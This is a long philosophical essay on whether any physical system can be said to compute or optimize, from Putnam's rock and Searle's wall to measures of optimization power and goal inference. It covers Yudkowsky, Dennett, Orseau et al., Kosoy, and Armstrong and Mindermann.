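In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would be running any program, including any that the brain runs. Unlike Putnam, Searle doesn't construct the mapping. He thinks that a tighter definition of computation, such as one that requires causal relations between program states, could probably exclude the wall.

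Excluding the wall wouldn't satisfy Searle, because his main claim is that syntax, the treatment of physical things as symbols such as 0s and 1s, is "not intrinsic to physics". He compares computers with carburettors and thermostats. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. A computer could be made of pigeons, provided that somebody can treat their pecks as 0s and 1s. Searle concludes that computation is relative to an observer who assigns the symbols. We might discover a pattern in the brain that matches a program, just as we might find a natural object shaped like a chair. But on his view the pattern doesn't function as a computation, nor the object as a chair, until someone uses or regards it as one.

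A simple circuit from Curtis-Trudel's *Computation in Context* (2024) shows what is right about this charge, because its electronics don't determine which of two logical functions it computes. The circuit outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise outputs 0 volts. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0, the same circuit computes OR, because the output is then 0 only if both inputs are 0.

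But the circuit is very different from the wall, because the observer can choose between only a few descriptions of it and the physics rules out the rest. For example, no way of labelling its voltages as 0 and 1 makes it compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. "Exclusive or" gives each output for two of the four possible pairs of inputs, whereas the circuit gives one output for a single pair and the other output for the remaining three. Chalmers makes the same point about computation in general. Most systems implement more than one automaton, and which one we mention may depend on our purposes, but whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective question. Searle could still insist that a pattern without a user isn't a computation, but that is a claim about whether computing requires a user, and it gives no reason to think that the wall is running WordStar.

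### Counterfactuals and structured states

Whether the wall and the rock stop counting as computers depends on what replaces the simple mapping account. Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock actually went through. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to none of the seven collections. Putnam argued that a perfect calculator could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but he also gave the calculator information about what the surroundings would do in the meantime. Chalmers thinks this is hardly better than giving it the next state.

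Putnam's mapping also leaves out any state of the automaton that the run never visits. Suppose the rules include "F leads to G", but F doesn't come up between 12:00 and 12:07. The mapping then assigns nothing to F. The rock reproduces only a trace, the list of states from one run, while an automaton also includes rules that the run doesn't use. Chalmers therefore requires every rule to hold counterfactually: if the system were in a state that maps to F, however it got there, it would go into one that maps to G.

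He then shows that this requirement is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose that the rock contains a *clock*, meaning any part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, and a *dial*, meaning any part that stays in whichever of its many states we put it. Marks on the rock would do as a dial. Take an automaton in which A and B lead to each other, F leads to G, and G leads to A. We can map the combined states of the clock and dial like this:

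| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | F | G | A | B |

Every rule now holds, including the rules for F and G. If somebody had set the dial to 2 at the start, the rock would have gone through F, G, A and B. More rows cover any further states. The clock must never run out, but Chalmers thinks this is not especially unrealistic. He also thinks that most physical systems probably contain things that serve as a clock and a dial. So almost all of Putnam's theorem is restored, with the counterfactuals included.

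Chalmers traces the problem to automata without inputs, which can only follow a fixed path until they repeat. With inputs the path can branch, and the clock fails because it does the same thing whatever the input is. But a system that records all its inputs avoids this failure. Each possible sequence of inputs puts it into a different physical state, and we can map that state to whichever state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The machine that always outputs zero therefore does implement the prime-tester if we add a dial and a recorder, which Chalmers admits is counterintuitive.

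His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, in which a state is a list of components, like the squares on a tape, and the rules specify how each component depends on the others. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of the components' values. A rock can't meet these conditions by cheating, because every region would have to carry a record of everything that was in all the regions a step earlier. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

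This seems to be the best reply to Putnam, but it has problems. Chalmers concedes that the gigantic cheating systems remain logically possible and still count as implementations, though he thinks they shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details open. The demand for separate regions also causes trouble for ordinary computers that use virtual memory, which move data to wherever there is room. And every physical system still implements something, if only an automaton with a single state.

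Some philosophers doubt that counterfactuals should matter at all. Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection in an idle part of a machine could remove its conscious experience if everything that actually happened stayed the same. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full theorem and defends the weaker result that, over a finite time, every open system implements the trace of a given automaton running a program. If experience depends only on what actually happens, a critic of functionalism needs only the trace. The doubt is less convincing for computation itself, because nobody would say that a film of a calculator adding 2 and 3 can add, even though it shows the right steps in the right order.

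### Restricting the mapping

Another approach restricts the mapping rather than the automaton. Jack Copeland argued in 1996 that Putnam's mapping is illegitimate because Putnam constructs it after the fact. In a genuine computational description, we first decide which physical states stand for what, and then use the computation to work out what the system will do. Putnam starts with the computation and divides the rock's history into states that match it. Someone using his mapping at 12:03 to predict what happens at 12:06 must already know which states the rock will be in then. This is a good objection to Putnam's rock, but it has less force against a reliable clock, whose future states we may know well enough to write the mapping in advance.

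Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that physical states which map to the same computational state must be physically similar. Under this requirement, the collections s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ could not all count as A, because they have nothing in common except that the rock was in them during odd-numbered minutes. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, also proposes a limit on which physical states can implement the same computational state. Chalmers had declined to argue along these lines because he doubted that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural groupings that could support such a limit. The similarity requirement also fits real computers awkwardly. A 1 may be an electric charge in one part of a machine and a magnetized spot in another, and these are alike mainly in how the machine uses them.

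Semantic accounts limit computation to systems whose states represent something. Shagrir defends such a view in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). It excludes the rock if rocks don't represent anything. But the mathematical theory of computation doesn't seem to use the notion of representation, so the requirement may not fit computer science. The requirement also doesn't solve the problem if representation is itself a matter of interpretation, because an observer who can decide what the rock's states mean can again make the rock compute anything.

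On mechanistic accounts, a system computes only if it has parts whose function is to compute. An advantage of these accounts is that they can explain malfunction. If a computer meant to add returns 6 for 2 plus 3, it has miscomputed the sum, whereas on Chalmers's account it has correctly implemented some other computation. As with representation, whether a system computes is then only as objective as the functions of its parts.

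Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks the mappings instead of banning some of them. An interpretation consists of two functions, one from physical states to the states of the abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions in the physical system. It must preserve the machine's counterfactuals, and simpler interpretations rank higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes simplicity as the length of the shortest program that turns the physical description into the computational one. For the circuit, such a program needs little more than "5 volts is 1, 0 volts is 0", however long the circuit runs. For Putnam's rock, it has to specify seven collections of states for seven minutes, and it would normally need more for a longer run. This explains well why the rock's computation seems to come from the mapping rather than the rock, but a program's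 length depends on the language it is written in.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini aim to exclude the rock outright. They present the view of their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) in a short online summary, *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. Their robust mapping account has three conditions:

- The system has physical states for every value of every variable in the computation.
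- The physical transitions map onto the computational transitions.
- Each physical state that maps to a computational state is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as that computational state is.

The last condition matters most. Suppose a rock warms up in the morning sun through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3, and we map these to 0, 1, 0 and 1. We can tell from the temperature whether the computation is at its first 1 or its second, which we can't tell from the 1 alone. The physical state is therefore too informative, and the mapping fails. A clock is also too informative, because its reading shows how far the run has gone, and so is a recorder, because it keeps past inputs that a prime-tester would have discarded. The condition seems to exclude Chalmers's awkward cases without requiring separate regions.

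But the condition may exclude too much if a physical state includes every detail. A chip that has just switched may be slightly warmer than one that hasn't, so its temperature may carry a trace of the previous step that the stored 0 or 1 doesn't. The condition then has to apply to a description of the chip that leaves out such traces. Somebody must choose that description, although for a chip the choice hardly seems arbitrary.

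### Relative but not trivial

All these replies deny that the rock implements every automaton. Curtis-Trudel thinks we can accept that it does and still avoid triviality. On his account, implementation is a relation between a physical system, a computational model and a *labelling scheme*, which groups physical states into types and labels each type. Putnam shows only that for every automaton there is some scheme under which the rock implements it, and he needs a different scheme for each.

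Curtis-Trudel compares this with counting. The philosopher Gottlob Frege observed in 1884 that if you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask for the number, they can't answer until they know whether you mean cards or packs. The same pile is 52 cards and one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we have said what to count, the pile determines the answer. Similarly, once we have said that 5 volts is 1 and 0 volts is 0, we can discover by measurement whether a circuit computes AND.

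The choice of scheme needn't be arbitrary either. Engineers design digital circuits to have two stable voltage levels, so it makes sense to group states by those levels. Neuroscientists have reason to group brain states by the brain's known structures and activity. A rock computes nothing under a scheme that refers to neurons and their firing rates, because it has no neurons. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a response to Anderson and Piccinini, Curtis-Trudel asks which ways of regarding systems best serve our scientific ends, instead of which single account captures the nature of computation.

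Curtis-Trudel accepts that if the best schemes for brains don't apply to laptops, then laptops don't compute relative to those schemes. He also doubts that there is an informative general account of when one scheme is better than another. Frege's cards are an easier case for the contextualist than Putnam's rock, because the concept "card" is available before anyone counts, whereas the rock's scheme is built from its history. Curtis-Trudel says that under the alternating scheme we can accurately predict that the rock will be in A after B, but we know this only because we constructed the scheme to make it true. Relativity to a scheme is harmless if the scheme can turn out not to fit, so the contextualist still needs something like Copeland's rule against fitting the scheme to the history afterwards.

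The triviality arguments have nonetheless refuted the simple mapping account. The strongest is probably Chalmers's own construction with the clock, the dial and the recorder. It shows that a mapping can preserve all the transitions, even those that never occur, and still carry almost no information about how the system is organized. It doesn't show that every system implements every computation under the stricter accounts, or that computation exists only relative to an observer.

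### Mappings and targets compared

The argument against optimization has the same form, but with a target in place of a mapping.

| | Computation | Optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical fact | The rock never repeats a total state | The rock has one actual history |
| What the observer supplies | A mapping that turns this history into a run of the automaton | A utility function that is highest for this history |
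| Disputed premise | Any mapping that preserves the transitions is enough | Any target that the system achieves is enough |
| Conclusion | The rock implements every automaton without inputs | The rock optimizes something |

Putnam's conclusion is the stronger one. He can find a mapping for any automaton his opponent names first. But if we first name "being at the top of the hill" as the target, a rock at the bottom fails, and no further argument makes it succeed. The trivial utility function shows only that everything optimizes *something*, which is closer to the mild claim that everything implements at least some automaton.

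An observer could show that the rock optimizes *everything* only if they were also free to relabel its states. They could then group the rock's states into a sequence of chess positions, call the last one checkmate and claim that the rock had won the game. This repeats Putnam's construction, and the replies to Putnam apply to it directly.

Many targets don't need such labels. Searle himself says that a thermostat, unlike a computer, is defined by its physical effect. Whether a room stays near 20 degrees doesn't depend on anyone treating the temperature as a symbol. Even when labels are involved, the result may not depend on them. Suppose a chess program stores a score for each move as a string of 0s and 1s and plays the move with the highest score. If we relabel each 0 as 1 and each 1 as 0, the highest number becomes the lowest, and the program now minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a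 score, but it still plays the same move.

Labels matter more if we define an optimizer by its algorithm, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* does. Under the simple mapping account, a rock might be running a search too, and the definition would exclude hardly anything. Chalmers's account can avoid this problem if we specify the search as having separate parts for proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Describing the search as just a sequence of states would not avoid it.

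Of the replies to Putnam, the appeal to counterfactuals carries over most naturally to optimization. A trace is to an automaton roughly what a single history is to Flint's basin of attraction, and in both cases we ask not only what the system did but also what it would have done from other starting points. In both debates, though, getting all the counterfactuals right isn't enough if the observer may use all of them to construct the interpretation. Chalmers can build a mapping from everything the clock and dial would do, and McGregor and colleagues can build an environment from everything the rock would do in response to pushes. Copeland's rule carries over as the demand to name a target in advance, but the undisturbed rock still qualifies as an optimizer under that rule.

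Other replies to the charge fit optimization badly. A requirement of physical similarity would exclude checkmate, which is a good target although checkmates on a wooden board, on a screen and by post have little physically in common. A semantic condition would require an optimizer to represent its goal, which would exclude natural selection and the marble on a sloping tray. Chalmers's structured states have no counterpart in Flint's definition, because a ball can roll to the bottom of a valley without parts that interact in a special way. Anderson and Piccinini's third condition concerns what we can learn from a state about the steps of a computation, but a target needn't specify any steps.

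The contextualist reply carries over to optimization, where it amounts to treating the target as a parameter, as Altair does. But people who ask what a system optimizes for usually want to know which target belongs to the system, not which one suits their inquiry. Curtis-Trudel explicitly leaves open whether any scheme is privileged independently of the inquiry.

Optimization also comes in degrees, while implementation, on most of these accounts, is all or nothing. Someone who measures optimization can therefore include the rock and give it a score of zero, as long as the target covers everything that a rock could do, whereas someone who denies that the rock computes must find a condition that it fails. Chalmers can say something similar about automata with one state, since everything implements them and implementing one therefore reveals nothing about a system.

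But the score helps only if the choice of target is already constrained. The marble that never moved got 15 bits for the one history it actually had. A score also requires a reference distribution, and implementation requires nothing equivalent. Chalmers can ask whether a system would go from F to G without asking how probable F was, so even a complete answer to Putnam wouldn't tell us how strongly anything optimizes.

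Millhouse's criterion might help with the choice of target, since it is also a matter of degree. A target fitted to a history, like a mapping fitted to a rock, normally takes longer to state as the history gets longer, whereas "stay near 20 degrees" stays short however long the thermostat runs. But "stay where you are", as a target for an undisturbed rock, also stays short, so length alone doesn't distinguish the rock from the thermostat.

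## Thirty coin flips: does a simple goal count for more?

Someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails, one of 2³⁰ (about a billion) equally likely strings. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* asks how we know that no hidden mind wanted exactly that string. If we accept the string as the target, his formula gives 30 bits of optimization, because no other string is as good. But specifying the target also takes 30 bits, as many as describing the string directly, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the description.

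### What a goal costs

Yudkowsky's rule is that a goal has to shorten the total message:

saving = bits to list the behaviour plainly − (bits for "there is an optimizer" + bits for its target + bits for its power + bits for whatever these leave open)

He describes this as a kind of bookkeeping. Some of the evidence is needed to justify the claim that an optimizer exists, some to justify the claims about its target and its power, and anything left over is an "epistemic profit".

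Suppose that the 30 flips had instead produced 27 heads and 3 tails, and that somebody proposes the target "as many heads as possible".

| | Random-looking string | 27 heads, 3 tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain list of results | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Target | 30 (this exact string) | 1 (heads, not tails) |
| Power | 0 (it never misses) | 4 (it missed 3 times, out of a possible 0 to 15) |
| What is left open | 0 | 12 (which 3 flips were tails) |
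| Saving | 0 | 13 |

The table leaves out the bits needed to say that there is an optimizer at all, so describing the random-looking string with an optimizer takes slightly more bits than describing it without one. Yudkowsky's formula gives 27 heads a score of 17.9 bits. If we subtract the 5 bits used to state the target and the power, we get almost exactly the number of bits saved.

This deals with post-hoc targets without forbidding them. An observer may look at the string first and then search for a target that fits. But there are 2³⁰ possible strings and fewer than 2²¹ descriptions of 20 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 500 can have a description that saves 10 bits. The search will nearly always fail on a random string, as long as the observer chose the description language before seeing it.

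It also supplies the narrow prior that Robin Hanson asked for. Yudkowsky told him in the comments on *Optimization* that a Bayesian comes to believe in an optimizer exactly when somebody trying to send the shortest message would mention the optimizer's preferences. Each extra bit in a target's description halves the target's prior probability, so "exactly this string", which takes 30 bits to describe, has a prior of about one in a billion.

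But the 27 heads don't show that the coin has a goal. "The coin is biased toward heads" also takes 17 bits and doesn't mention goals, so the coin fails Yudkowsky's test, as does a coin that always lands heads. In his view, descriptions in terms of goals work better than mechanical ones when we can disturb a system in so many ways that we can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome, as with Deep Blue. A mind that could model every neuron in a human brain might not need to describe even people in terms of goals to predict them.

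### Patterns that are there whether or not anyone sees them

Dennett (1991) gives a philosophical version of the message-length test in *Real Patterns*. He asks whether beliefs and desires are real, and begins with a simpler question about pictures. Each of his six pictures has 900 black or white dots in ten rows of ninety. A program made each picture by printing every row as ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, which forms five black bars, and then adding some amount of random noise.

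Sending a picture of bars dot by dot takes 900 bits. One can instead describe the bars and list the dots that don't match. If nine dots don't match, their number and positions take about 80 bits. If a quarter don't match, they take about 735 bits, which is still a saving. If half don't match, they take about 905 bits, which is more than sending every dot. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

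In a footnote, he considers a case like that of the mind that wanted exactly this string. We could name the pictures A to F and send a single letter instead of 900 bits. But a general system needs a name for every possible picture, and most of those names would have to be about 900 bits long.

On this view, observers affect only which patterns get noticed. We see the bars because our eyes are good at detecting edges. If a noisy picture were printed as hexadecimal digits, we would probably see nothing in it, and a creature with different senses or interests might see patterns we miss. Dennett thinks those patterns would be there all along. He calls his position a mild realism, and applies it to beliefs and desires because attributing them to people helps us so much in predicting what they do.

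Dennett's test is weaker than Yudkowsky's because he compares a description only with a plain list of the data, not with its best rival. He accepts that the same data may have several efficient descriptions, each of which captures a real pattern. A coin that always lands heads has a real pattern, but we can't use his test to decide whether to describe it with a goal.

Dennett treats high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour, but *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates this. One difficulty is that nobody can recover a chess player's exact moves from the goal "she wants to win". Dennett accepts descriptions that lose detail, and says that for some purposes "bars with 25% noise" is enough. But somebody then has to decide which details we can do without, and that choice depends on their interests.

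### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a way to calculate whether a goal or a mechanism better explains a system's behaviour. It compares two explanations of a record of the system's inputs and outputs. In one, the system is a *device*, a rule that goes directly from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an *agent*, which has a goal and usually does what best achieves it.

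1. Give each possible device a prior weight, and work out the average probability that a device would have produced these outputs.
2. Do the same for each possible agent.
3. Start with even odds between the two classes and apply Bayes' rule, which makes the probability that the system is an agent equal to the second average divided by the sum of both.

This is still a comparison of message lengths, because an output with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode.

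The test environment is a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenters choose. A device responds only to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations. Assigning one of four moves to each situation gives about 10¹⁴ possible rules, and the calculation also allows for occasional departures from a rule. An agent wants one of the four balloons and knows the map. On each step it takes a best move with some fixed probability. The observer doesn't know that probability, so the calculation averages over all its possible values.

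The results below are in bits, converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

| What the triangle does | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 121 | 104 | above 99.9% |
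| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | 8% |

The verdicts are mostly sensible. The wasteful route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction rule predicts the path even worse than a goal does. In another test, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. It was clearly classed as a device because "turn right at a wall" is a very short rule, although the triangle could also be described as wanting to avoid walls.

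The last row is less satisfactory. With four possible moves, a plain list takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits for 100 random steps. Both explanations are longer than that, so by Yudkowsky's rule neither gains any support. The calculation still gives a 92% chance of a device, because it considers only those two explanations.

The result also depends on which agents the observer includes. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Describing this path takes 133 bits if the triangle is treated as an agent with a single fixed goal and 93 bits if it is treated as a device, so the device description wins. If agents may change their goals, the agent description takes only 44 bits and wins by 49. Each change makes the description longer, which discourages observers from adding changes freely. A switch at step 31 adds 5 bits, plus the bits needed to name the new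 goal. An observer who says the rock "wanted" to be in the field until somebody kicked it would have to add bits for every such change.

Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective. They also discuss a case too complex for the grid, the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position, without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, which is a strong reason to describe it as having a goal. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* differs because it requires an internal search.

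In the grid, agents and devices are distinct because none of the devices can plan. If a device may be any computer program, the boundary becomes much less clear. One such program contains a general planner and the goal "win at Go". It is a mechanical rule from inputs to outputs, and it is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues point out that this puts a fixed limit on how much worse the device description can be, however long we watch the system.

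They suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But if agents face no such penalty for planning, everything may start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goals. That might work well in practice, but the system's behaviour gives us no reason to double the penalty rather than triple it.

### Kosoy's measure

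The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that avoids the contest between two classes. It asks how hard it is to find behaviour that serves the goal as well as the system's own behaviour does. For a given goal and set of beliefs, Kosoy's measure g is

g = length of the shortest policy that does at least as well − length of the goal − cost of the beliefs

A policy's final score is the highest g it gets for any combination of goal and beliefs. The penalty for the beliefs measures how far they depart from a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more to those with shorter programs.

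For example, suppose that the shortest policy that plays chess as well as a certain machine takes 10,000 bits, the goal takes 300 and the beliefs take 200. The machine then scores 9,500. If the goal is instead "do exactly what this machine does", it takes about 10,000 bits to state, and the score drops to about zero. The doom environment of McGregor and colleagues fails in the same way, because the bits for the beliefs are also subtracted, and the beliefs contain the whole policy.

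This also helps with the undisturbed rock, whose goal is short. Every policy does at least as well as itself, so g can't exceed the length of the system's own policy. "Stay put" is a very short policy, so the rock scores almost nothing, whatever goal we give it. An ordinary thermostat scores almost nothing too. On Kosoy's measure, a system with a short goal scores high only if achieving that goal takes a much longer policy.

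This is difficult to arrange with program length alone, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is already a short description of a policy. One version of the measure therefore also counts computing time and memory. In chess, for example, recognizing checkmate is quick, but finding good moves takes either a long program or a lot of computation. Kosoy later realized that a version based only on length can also work, because the universal prior is uncomputable. If the goal and beliefs are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power with policies as the outcomes and simpler policies treated as more probable, so the baseline also depends on description length.

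### When the system may be irrational

These proposals assume that a system with a goal mostly does what is good for that goal. People often fail to do so, and in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer about someone's preferences without assuming anything about how rational that person is. In their setup, the observer already knows the person's complete policy, so watching the person would add no information.

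They describe a person as a pair, a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if it produces the policy that the person actually follows. Any reward function fits with some planner. More surprisingly, some absurd pairs are also very simple:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
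- The reward is 1 for doing what the person in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Under these three pairs, the person wants nothing, is perfectly rational, or is perfectly anti-rational. To prove that the pairs are simple, we take the shortest pair that fits, run its planner on its reward function to get the policy, and wrap the policy in one of the three constructions above. Running the planner and wrapping the policy each take only a few lines of code in any reasonable programming language. If the shortest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200, none of the absurd pairs takes more than 1,000,200 bits.

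A fourth problem arises if we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts. The policy is the same and the description is hardly any longer, but the person is now described as wanting the opposite of everything. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, although he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two opposite goals would lead her to the same move. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be relying on his confidence.

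Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their evidence is that a correct pair has to contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. The argument is plausible, but even the tie shown by the theorem means that simplicity can't pick out the right answer.

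Limiting the choice of planner removes many of the absurd pairs. Penalizing computing time doesn't remove them, since a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself. Kosoy's measure allows no free choice of planner, and it counts a policy as directed at a goal only if it is hard to do as well at that goal. Someone who plays brilliant chess does terribly at the goal of losing, and a trivial policy would do at least as well, so the measure doesn't count brilliant play as directed at losing. Orseau and colleagues impose a weaker limit, under which agents may take a best move with any probability from 0 to 1. If the only two moves were toward a balloon and away from it, their calculation would score a triangle that always fled the balloon as highly for wanting it as one that always approached.

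Armstrong and Mindermann call such limits *normative assumptions* and hold that observation alone can't supply them. In their view, people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about one another's preferences. The assumption is less controversial for optimization in general than for human beings, because "optimizing for X" already means tending to achieve X. A system that reliably achieves the opposite therefore isn't optimizing for X at all. But this follows only from the meaning of the word, and it doesn't tell us what a clumsy or biased system is trying to do.

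Looking inside the system may help. If Alice's decision procedure estimates the strength of the cards and calls when she is likely to win, she wants the money. If it estimates Bob's hand from his behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose, she wants Bob. But this works only if we know which state of her brain stands for "probability of winning", which brings back the dispute about labels in Searle's wall.

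### Which language?

A description has a length only in some language. The standard choice is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. The length of the shortest program that prints a string x on machine U is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K_U(x). According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

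K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Machine U can run any program written for V if we first give it an interpreter, and c is the length of that interpreter. Since c doesn't depend on x, it hardly matters for a long enough string.

Thirty coin flips are too short a string for the choice of machine to be negligible. Even a compact interpreter usually takes a few hundred bits, and in principle there is no upper limit. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, which starts with a million random bits and an ordinary universal machine. A second machine prints those bits when given the program "0". If a program begins with "1", it drops the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is still universal, and every other string takes just one more bit to describe than before. But the random string, which took about a million bits to describe, now takes one. A similar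 machine could have a one-bit name for the 30 coin flips, and "a mind wanted exactly this string" would then count as a simple explanation.

The invariance theorem is more useful for prediction than for deciding whether something has a goal. If one description predicts each flip better than another, its advantage grows with every flip and eventually exceeds any constant, so people who start with different languages will come to agree. But a goal and its best mechanical rival may predict the same behaviour equally well. The rival can be the planner with the goal built in, and its disadvantage never exceeds the length of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs also stay within a constant of the shortest pair. Changing the language can shift the gap between two descriptions by as much as the combined length of the interpreters that translate each language into the other, so it may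 change which of these descriptions is shorter, however much data we collect.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a related measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2 to the power of minus its Kolmogorov complexity. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proves that one can choose the universal machine so that a single environment decides almost the entire score. The program "1" produces the chosen environment, which gives it half of the possible weight. All other environments need programs that begin with a long row of zeros. If the row has at least ten zeros, these environments together get less than a thousandth of the possible weight. A rock would then score well if the chosen environment rewarded keeping still.

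Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a stronger result about AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward under a simplicity-weighted mixture of all computable environments. They choose a machine that makes one particular environment very simple. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, but gives zero reward forever after any departure from it. An agent that starts out believing it is in this environment won't risk departing from the policy unless it already expects very little reward from following it, and while it follows the policy, it never sees evidence against the belief. AIXI can therefore end up following almost any computable policy. By the same method, a suitable machine gives nearly the highest possible intelligence score to the policy of doing nothing. The environment is very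 similar to the doom environment of McGregor and colleagues, but here a change of language makes it simple.

Kosoy's measure is less fragile, because changing the machine alters it by at most a constant. Switching between two ordinary programming languages would probably make little difference to a score of a million bits, but it might wipe out a score of 50 bits.

### Could nature choose the language?

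Müller's rigged machine is obviously artificial, so we might look for a principle that excludes it. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are hard to simulate. The rigged machine needs only one bit to simulate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to simulate the rigged one. Feeding each machine random bits, so that it turns into one of the machines it can simulate, produces a random walk among machines. If this walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, natural machines should come up often and rigged ones rarely, and we could use the frequencies as weights.

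Müller proves that the walk never settles into stable frequencies. There is an endless chain of machines, each very likely to turn into the next, and a walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but then we have to choose the set.

We could instead require that a machine and a reference machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter reply that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by their own figures, the rule might not exclude much anyway. The machine that favours a given policy can simulate an ordinary one with as few as 10 extra bits. Simulating the favouring machine on the ordinary one takes roughly as many bits as the ordinary machine's own description plus the policy, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very short.

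We could also take the vocabulary from physics. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, and that this helps to determine what people mean and want. We could then measure description length in a language whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties, perhaps mass and charge. This would rule out a one-word name for a random string. It would also make "reach the lowest point" a short goal and "checkmate" an extremely long one, because checkmates have so little in common physically. A long series of games might make up for the length of the definition of checkmate, but a ball in a valley would start with a large advantage over a chess computer, which seems the wrong way round.

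Naturalness wouldn't determine the exact lengths either. Müller gives the example of a box of gas. To measure the complexity of its state, we have to write the state as a string, which means deciding whether to list the positions or the velocities first, and in what format. Physics gives no reason to prefer one of these encodings, and switching between them can change the complexity. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. That seems right for exact values, but some encodings can still be better than others. Swapping positions and velocities takes a very short program, while the rigged machine needs a million bits.

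Hibbard suggests a more modest solution: specifying environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and setting limits on the length of the programs. Numerical variables describe much of the physical world, and short numerical programs tend to respond smoothly to small changes, as physical things often do. This gives a reason for the choice of language, though it is still a choice. Refusing to choose would be no more neutral. Hibbard also proves that if all environments of a given size have equal weight and never repeat a state, every agent gets the same score, because the past gives no information about the future. A measure that distinguishes good agents from bad ones therefore has to favour some environments over others.

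Some ties remain even after the language is settled. In the test where the triangle changed its goal, part of its route ran along a corridor, and Orseau and colleagues couldn't calculate at that stage which balloon it was heading for. "Go to the green balloon" and "go to the blue balloon" are equally short, and they predict the same moves as long as both balloons are at the far end of the corridor.

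## The frog, the fly and the pellet: goals that coincide until something changes

The two balloons stay tied only until the corridor forks and the triangle has to turn toward one or the other. A frog in a pond may never face such a choice. It flicks out its tongue at small, dark things that move, and in a pond nearly all of these are flies or other edible insects. We could say that the frog's target is flies, food, or small dark moving things. These targets are coextensive, meaning they agree on every situation observed so far. They stop agreeing when an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog swallows it, because the pellet is a small dark moving thing but is neither a fly nor food.

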